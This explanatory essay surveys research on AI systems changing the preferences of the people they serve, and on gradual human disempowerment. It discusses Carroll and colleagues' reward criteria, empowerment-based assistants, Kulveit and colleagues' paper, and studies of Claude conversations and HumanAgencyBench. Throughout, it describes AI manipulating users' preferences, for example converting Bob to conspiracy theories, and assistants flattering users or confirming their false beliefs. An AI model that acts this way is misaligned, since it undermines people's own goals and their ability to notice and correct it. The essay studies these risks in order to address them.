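An AI's uncertainty about a person's goal doesn't settle whether to judge outcomes by the person's original preferences or by the ones they hold after the AI has influenced them. In an example invented for this report, someone values A at 0.4 and B at 0.6. An AI can deliver B, or it can persuade the person to value A at 1.0 and then deliver A. Persuasion scores higher under the later preferences (1.0 to 0.6), but delivering B scores higher under the original ones (0.6 to 0.4).

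Knowing all of these numbers exactly would not be enough for the AI to determine which comparison to use. Asking the person doesn't help, because they will choose B before the persuasion and A after it. The basic assistance game avoids the problem by treating θ as fixed, which amounts to using the original preferences. If the person's goal changes, an AI that assumes the goal is fixed will treat their new preference for A as evidence that they wanted A all along.

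Even with the same numbers, siding with the original preferences seems right if A is watching a lot of conspiracy videos, but wrong if A is regular exercise and the persuasion is what a good doctor would say.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, which Russell also co-authored and which appeared at the same conference as *Position*. In their model, an action can change θ as well as the world. Their main example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. The first one he sees scores −100, and each later one scores 100. The total is 0 after two steps and 100 after three, so a system that maximizes the total of Bob's satisfaction at each moment will convert him.

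They also prove a more general result for a simple case with two possible sets of preferences and no way back from the second to the first. A system that maximises the person's total moment-by-moment satisfaction will cause the change if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average long-run satisfaction can be higher after the change than it could ever be without it. This improves on Mitelut's claim because it states a condition for the incentive, whereas Mitelut's summary calls the outcome guaranteed. Planning less far ahead doesn't reliably help, since clickbait attracts clicks immediately and loses users' trust only later.

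Carroll and colleagues then compare eight criteria for what an aligned AI should maximise. The third column below applies each one to the invented example, assuming that persuasion takes a separate step, that doing nothing is worth 0, and that the person's preferences wouldn't have changed without the AI.

| Criterion | Preferences that judge the result | Choice in the example | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
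| Real-time reward | Those held at each moment | Persuade | Rewards making people easier to satisfy, as with Bob |
| Final reward | Those held at the end | Persuade | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | Those held at the start | Deliver B | Locks in wants that the person might outgrow |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have developed without the AI | Deliver B | Gives up on helping people do better than that, and can still influence them |
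| Constrained real-time reward | Those held at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Deliver B | Often leaves the AI unable to do anything |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Deliver B | Allows quick manipulation and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Depends on the set | Somebody has to choose the set, and the AI may still push people away from it |
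| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Either | Often permits only doing nothing |

Initial reward can serve a person badly, even though it looks safe. It resembles what Mitelut tried when he froze the AI's estimate of the person's values. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, but he would hate the life. An AI that serves his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him at it while he is miserable. It also changes his preferences along the way, even though its objective doesn't account for the change.

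Myopic reward is the closest of the eight to Herd's instruction-following AI, and neither would stop a slow drift in what the person asks for.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, requires the AI's behaviour to be at least as good as doing nothing by every set of preferences the person could come to have. It also rules out any option if another is better by some of those preferences and worse by none. In the invented example, this allows persuasion, because the ratings of 0.4 and 1.0 are both above zero and neither option is better by both sets of preferences. So although ParetoUD is often too strict to permit any action, it can still let an AI talk people out of what they wanted.

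Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution. Designers can build AI that does very little, or they can decide for themselves which kinds of influence are acceptable. Mitelut's proposal takes the second option, because someone has to decide which goals serve a person's well-being.

### Rewarding an assistant for widening choices

A different approach rewards the assistant for giving people more options instead of judging outcomes by preferences. In the invented example, such an assistant would try to keep both A and B available. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, built assistants like this for simulated agents. The simplest version counts the states the agent being helped can reach within a certain number of steps. This count is hard to compute in a large world,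 so they also used entropy, which measures how widely the agent's likely future states are spread.

In a small grid world, the assistant learned to stand on a switch that held a door open, which let the other agent reach an apple, though nobody had told the assistant that the apple was the goal. In a foraging game, it did about as well as an assistant trained directly on the other agent's reward. In a game of tag, it did better than such an assistant, possibly because the choice score gives feedback at every step, whereas getting caught happens only occasionally.

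Franzmeyer and colleagues' method failed when they put the apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. An assistant that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance to protect the agent's options, since a dead end leaves few places to go, and this kept the agent from its only goal. Looking further ahead solved the problem in the experiment, but it wouldn't help with someone who wants to take monastic vows, since giving up options for good is part of what they want.

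The entropy score also doesn't distinguish having options from being undecided, because it depends on what the agent is likely to do. Someone who knows exactly what they want will score low even if every option is available to them, and an assistant could raise their score by making them hesitate.

Newer work applies the idea to language models. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. In a small but encouraging study of 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong alternative 78% of the time. But if Mitelut is right that AI makes people more predictable, an assistant that takes over whatever is predictable could take over more and more of their work.

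Widening one person's choices can also narrow another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) put a bystander into grid worlds where an assistant maximised a single user's influence over what happens next. The bystander lost influence in 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions. Mitelut's wider formula would at least count the bystander, since it covers everyone an action affects. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) develops that idea further with an objective meant to spread power fairly across people and over time.

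### What Mitelut adds

Most parts of Mitelut's argument predate the 2023 preprint. Russell had described the incentive to change people, the 2022 recommender study had simulated it and tried a penalty, and Franzmeyer and colleagues had shown how to reward an assistant for leaving options open. Mitelut mainly extends the concern from engagement-driven feeds to any AI that people ask for help, including an honest one.

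The argument is more original in its use of psychology. Assistance games rely on people to correct the machine, which works only if they can tell when something has gone wrong. If people can keep their sense of agency after losing real control, even a non-deceptive machine could ask them about it, get an honest answer and still fail to detect the loss.

Mitelut also counts only goals that serve well-being, while Franzmeyer and colleagues count every reachable state. A supermarket that replaced its fresh food with a hundred more brands of cereal would give shoppers more reachable states but fewer goals that serve their well-being. This restriction brings Mitelut's measure closer to what people care about, but Mitelut doesn't yet have a score that can be calculated and tested, as Franzmeyer and colleagues did.

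## How does the argument compare with later work on gradual disempowerment?

In 2024, Mitelut gave Seth Herd a list of similar work that included *What failure looks like* (2019), a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The post describes a slow catastrophe and links Mitelut to the later literature on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces human participation in them.

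Christiano distinguishes goals that are easy to measure from goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice deserves his vote can't learn by trial and error, because they can't quickly see whether they succeeded. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, which favors measurable goals. In his scenario, police forces end up lowering the number of complaints by suppressing them. Investors own more and more on paper, while their advisers manipulate them into believing that their money is changing the world. People fix these problems for a while, but eventually the fixes also become too complicated to design without automated trial and error. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and doubts there would be a single moment when everyone agreed that things had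 gone wrong.

The deceived investor example is close to Mitelut's worry that people can keep their sense of agency after losing control. But Christiano presents the scenario as a problem that arises if intent alignment isn't solved, while Mitelut expects a similar loss even if it is. So the post supports Mitelut less than its inclusion on the list suggests.

### How institutions could stop needing people

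*Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, appeared at ICML a year after Mitelut's paper, also as a position paper. It claims that methods for aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions "are not sufficient". This is close to Mitelut's conclusion, but the reasoning is quite different.

Governments need people to pay taxes and staff the army. Companies need workers, and a culture needs people to create and pass on its ideas. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need has kept institutions roughly in line with human interests, since even a ruler who cares nothing for the public has to keep it productive. AI weakens the need by offering a cheaper or better substitute for people in almost every role. Managers and officials then come under pressure to use the substitute, and competitors replace those who refuse.

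Once that has happened, institutions can grow without looking after people. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens, much as some oil states can ignore theirs. Culture loses a safeguard too. In the past, a set of ideas that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out with them. If machines did the work, such ideas could spread indefinitely.

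Losses in one area also make it harder to recover in the others. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profits on lobbying and changing public opinion. The state also gains new tools for influencing its citizens' opinions, which makes it harder for them to organise. None of this requires a power-seeking AI. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss would be global and permanent, and could end in extinction, because keeping people alive and well takes a lot of resources that institutions would have other uses for.

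"Gradual Disempowerment" explains how people would lose political and economic power, which Mitelut's contest entry did not. Mitelut recommends Christiano's post, and Kulveit and colleagues cite it. That shared source is enough to explain the resemblance between the two papers, so the resemblance doesn't show that one influenced the other.

### A worker whose wishes haven't changed

A hypothetical dockworker wants decent pay, free weekends and some say in how the port is run. She gets most of this because ships have to wait when dockworkers strike. Then the port automates. She still wants the same things, and she has an honest AI assistant that will write a very good letter to management about them. But management can ignore the letter because a strike no longer costs the port anything.

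Mitelut's definition of agency includes the means to achieve one's goals, so a person who loses those means has lost agency even if nobody has altered her intentions. The definition is therefore broader than Mitelut's argument, which describes a process that works by altering intentions.

Suppose the law protects a worker's job and her union stays strong, but over two years her AI assistant persuades her that weekends don't matter. Mitelut would call this a loss, but the process that worries Kulveit and colleagues wouldn't have begun.

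| | Mitelut | Kulveit and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What people lose | Worthwhile goals they can choose and achieve | Influence over the economy, culture and the state |
| Scale | Individuals, repeated across society | Institutions, and eventually civilisation |
| Cause | AI changes what people want while trying to satisfy them | Competition replaces people with AI |
| Must preferences change? | Yes | No, though a change in culture would speed things up |
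| Remedy | Score agency separately from reward | Change institutions and their incentives, with no complete plan yet |

The remedies for one problem don't work well for the other. An agency score in the dockworker's own assistant would not help her in the first version of the story, because the assistant did not harm her. The port's AI could use such a score, and Mitelut's wider formula would include her, but a port that turned down automation for her sake would lose business to one that didn't. Any remedy for her has to bind all the competing ports at once, which is a job more for governments or unions than for AI designers.

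### Wouldn't people with aligned advisers notice?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a long critique written as rough notes, makes the best objection. A fairly small number of people run the leading states and AI companies. If alignment is solved, they can ask truthful, superintelligent assistants where events are heading. If they learned that they were about to lose everything, they would surely coordinate to stop it. The critic finds it hard to see concretely how Trump, Xi and the heads of AI labs would end up powerless.

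The critic also doubts the economic part of the argument. People who no longer earned wages could still own companies, and AI could invest their money for them. If AI systems earned wages, competition between cheap copies might push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left.

Kulveit's answer depends on whom the AI is aligned to. A government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution, and the people nominally in charge of large institutions often serve them more than they direct them. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king lost control of the money long ago. A reader objected that English kings didn't lose power quietly, since Charles I lost a civil war and was executed. The objection is fair. The example does show that a title can outlast the power that went with it, but the kings'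 loss of power looks more like a violent AI takeover than a gradual decline.

Good advice may also fail to help. Kulveit imagines an adviser that confirms the danger and says the government needs massive reform, but politely refuses to assist because destabilising the government is illegal. Another commenter pointed out that Hugo Chávez imposed price controls in Venezuela even though he could have consulted the best economists in the world, who would have warned him against the policy.

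The argument from competition is harder to dismiss. One defender of the paper proposed a simple model with two teams of humans and AI, in which the more powerful team at the end of each week survives. Team A tells its AI to maximise the team's power. Team B gives the same instruction but insists that its humans stay in charge. The defender expects Team A to win, with its humans no longer in control.

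This depends on how much keeping humans in charge slows B down. If the requirement lets A gain 1% a week on B, A will be 1.01⁵² ≈ 1.68 times as powerful as B after a year. If it doesn't slow B down at all, B keeps up. Critics think the disadvantage could be small, since the owners of an aligned AI can let it make every decision and still choose how to spend the profits. Defenders reply that checking whether an AI is aligned will stay expensive, and that teams willing to skip the check will win. Neither side has estimated the size of the disadvantage, so the model mostly shows where they disagree.

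The objection works against the claim that everyone will lose power, but much less well against the claim that most people will. The critic largely accepts this, and finds the process much more plausible if the owners of capital and AI keep their power while everyone else loses it. The critic guesses that a world where alignment is solved and all humans still end up powerless is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It makes little difference to the dockworker whether her influence has passed to the port's owners or to its machines.

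Owning shares wouldn't necessarily protect her either. A person who can still work won't starve if they lose their savings, but someone who lives entirely on dividends or state payments might if those stopped. People without work would rely more on the state to protect their income just when it had less reason to.

Part of the dispute is over what "aligned" means. Kulveit says the argument holds under a standard close to intent alignment, where AI does what its developer wants and approves of, and handles conflicts between those wants without doing anything egregiously bad. Kulveit accepts that the argument would fail for AI that carried out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The critic doesn't accept the argument even under the weaker standard, and worries far more about AI that seeks power.

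Mitelut's argument is useful here because the objection assumes that people who hear a warning will still want to act on it. One commenter on the 2025 paper made a similar point, that when a choice has one good result and one bad one, an AI can change what a person prefers by making either result more salient. The critic's own attempt to strengthen the thesis also relies on changing wants. In it, people come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down distant risks, and they adopt beliefs that justify handing over control. The critic found this version more persuasive than expected. Preference shift isn't necessary for gradual disempowerment, but it would help explain why people don't resist.

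The critic also suggests leaving much of the work until later, because a gradual problem gives people time to study it and powerful AI could help them respond. Christiano's scenario gives a reason to doubt this, since countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms proposed by Kulveit and colleagues and those in a similar account by Kasirzadeh. It notes that both accounts assume AI progress will continue without interruption. If progress stalled for a decade, ports and treasuries would still need people, and there would be more time to respond. However, waiting is sensible only if someone is measuring how much influence people have lost.

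### What researchers have measured

The largest study so far is *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, two of whom also worked on the gradual disempowerment paper. They analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They call people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

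The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly looked for the potential for disempowerment, such as when the AI confirms a user's delusions or when a user hands over moral judgements or important personal decisions. This potential isn't necessarily harmful. As the researchers point out, patients also rely on a doctor's account of their health, and this is usually fine. They therefore searched separately for signs of actual harm, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written.

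| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Signs of a distorted value judgement | None found |
| Moderate or severe potential of any kind, in conversations about relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
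| The same, in conversations about software | Under 1% |

These rates are low, but AI assistants have a great many conversations, and 0.076% of 100 million a day would be 76,000. The exact figures are less certain than they look, because Claude models did the screening and rating. Over 95% of the ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation that a person would call moderate could be rated severe and still count as agreement. The rates could also be too low, because the screening step missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who regret following the AI's advice may never come back to say so.

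The result most relevant to Mitelut's argument is that, in a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. Even a model trained to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes gave a higher score to the more disempowering answer. This is good evidence that approval is a poor safeguard, but not that Claude changed what anyone wanted. People who arrive hoping for agreement will like getting it, and the researchers allow that some users want to defer.

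There is also some evidence that people don't notice when they lose control. The researchers summarised roughly 50 cases of each kind of harm. Users who had sent messages written by Claude to partners or relatives often regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those who had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs went on believing them, even after losing money or relationships. This suggests that Mitelut's claim is true of some losses of control but not others.

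But the study doesn't measure agency loss as Mitelut defines it. Under the study's definition, losing a skill is disempowering only if the person needs that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values, so forgetting how to navigate by the stars after buying a GPS device doesn't count. A prisoner can also be empowered within the limits of prison. By that standard, the dockworker is fully empowered because she understands her situation and acts on her values, even though nobody has to listen to her.

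For the same reason, the study provides little direct evidence about gradual disempowerment. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection, which is that people who use AI will probably outcompete people who don't before AI replaces people outright. If the users' work reflects their values poorly, the economy and culture could start to drift while humans still hold the jobs. This is plausible, but the study doesn't test it.

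The study also can't show lasting effects, because it examines single conversations. It can't show, for example, whether someone who asked for a hundred romantic messages has since lost the ability to write their own. It also has no comparison group. Users typically sought confirmation of their false beliefs and built on it, and some might have found it elsewhere without Claude. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers don't know why, and a change in who leaves ratings could explain it.

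*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests AI assistants instead of observing their users. Language models simulate users' questions, check that the questions are suitable and grade the answers. The benchmark tests six behaviours based on philosophical and scientific theories of agency: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries.

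Support for agency was low to moderate overall and varied widely between developers. Anthropic's models scored best across the six behaviours together but worst on avoiding value manipulation, the behaviour closest to Mitelut's concern. Support for agency also didn't consistently improve as models became more capable or better at following instructions. This is modest evidence against the idea that better alignment with what users ask for will by itself produce support for agency.

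Because the benchmark grades replies to simulated users, it can't show whether real people end up with fewer goals or weaker preferences of their own. It also doesn't measure whether institutions still need people. David Duvenaud, who worked on both the Claude study and the gradual disempowerment paper, has pointed to an early project, the Gradual Disempowerment Index, which aims to track how much agency people are losing over time. To capture what happened to the dockworker, the index would need data such as workers' share of income and how often public opinion changes policy, which chat transcripts don't contain.
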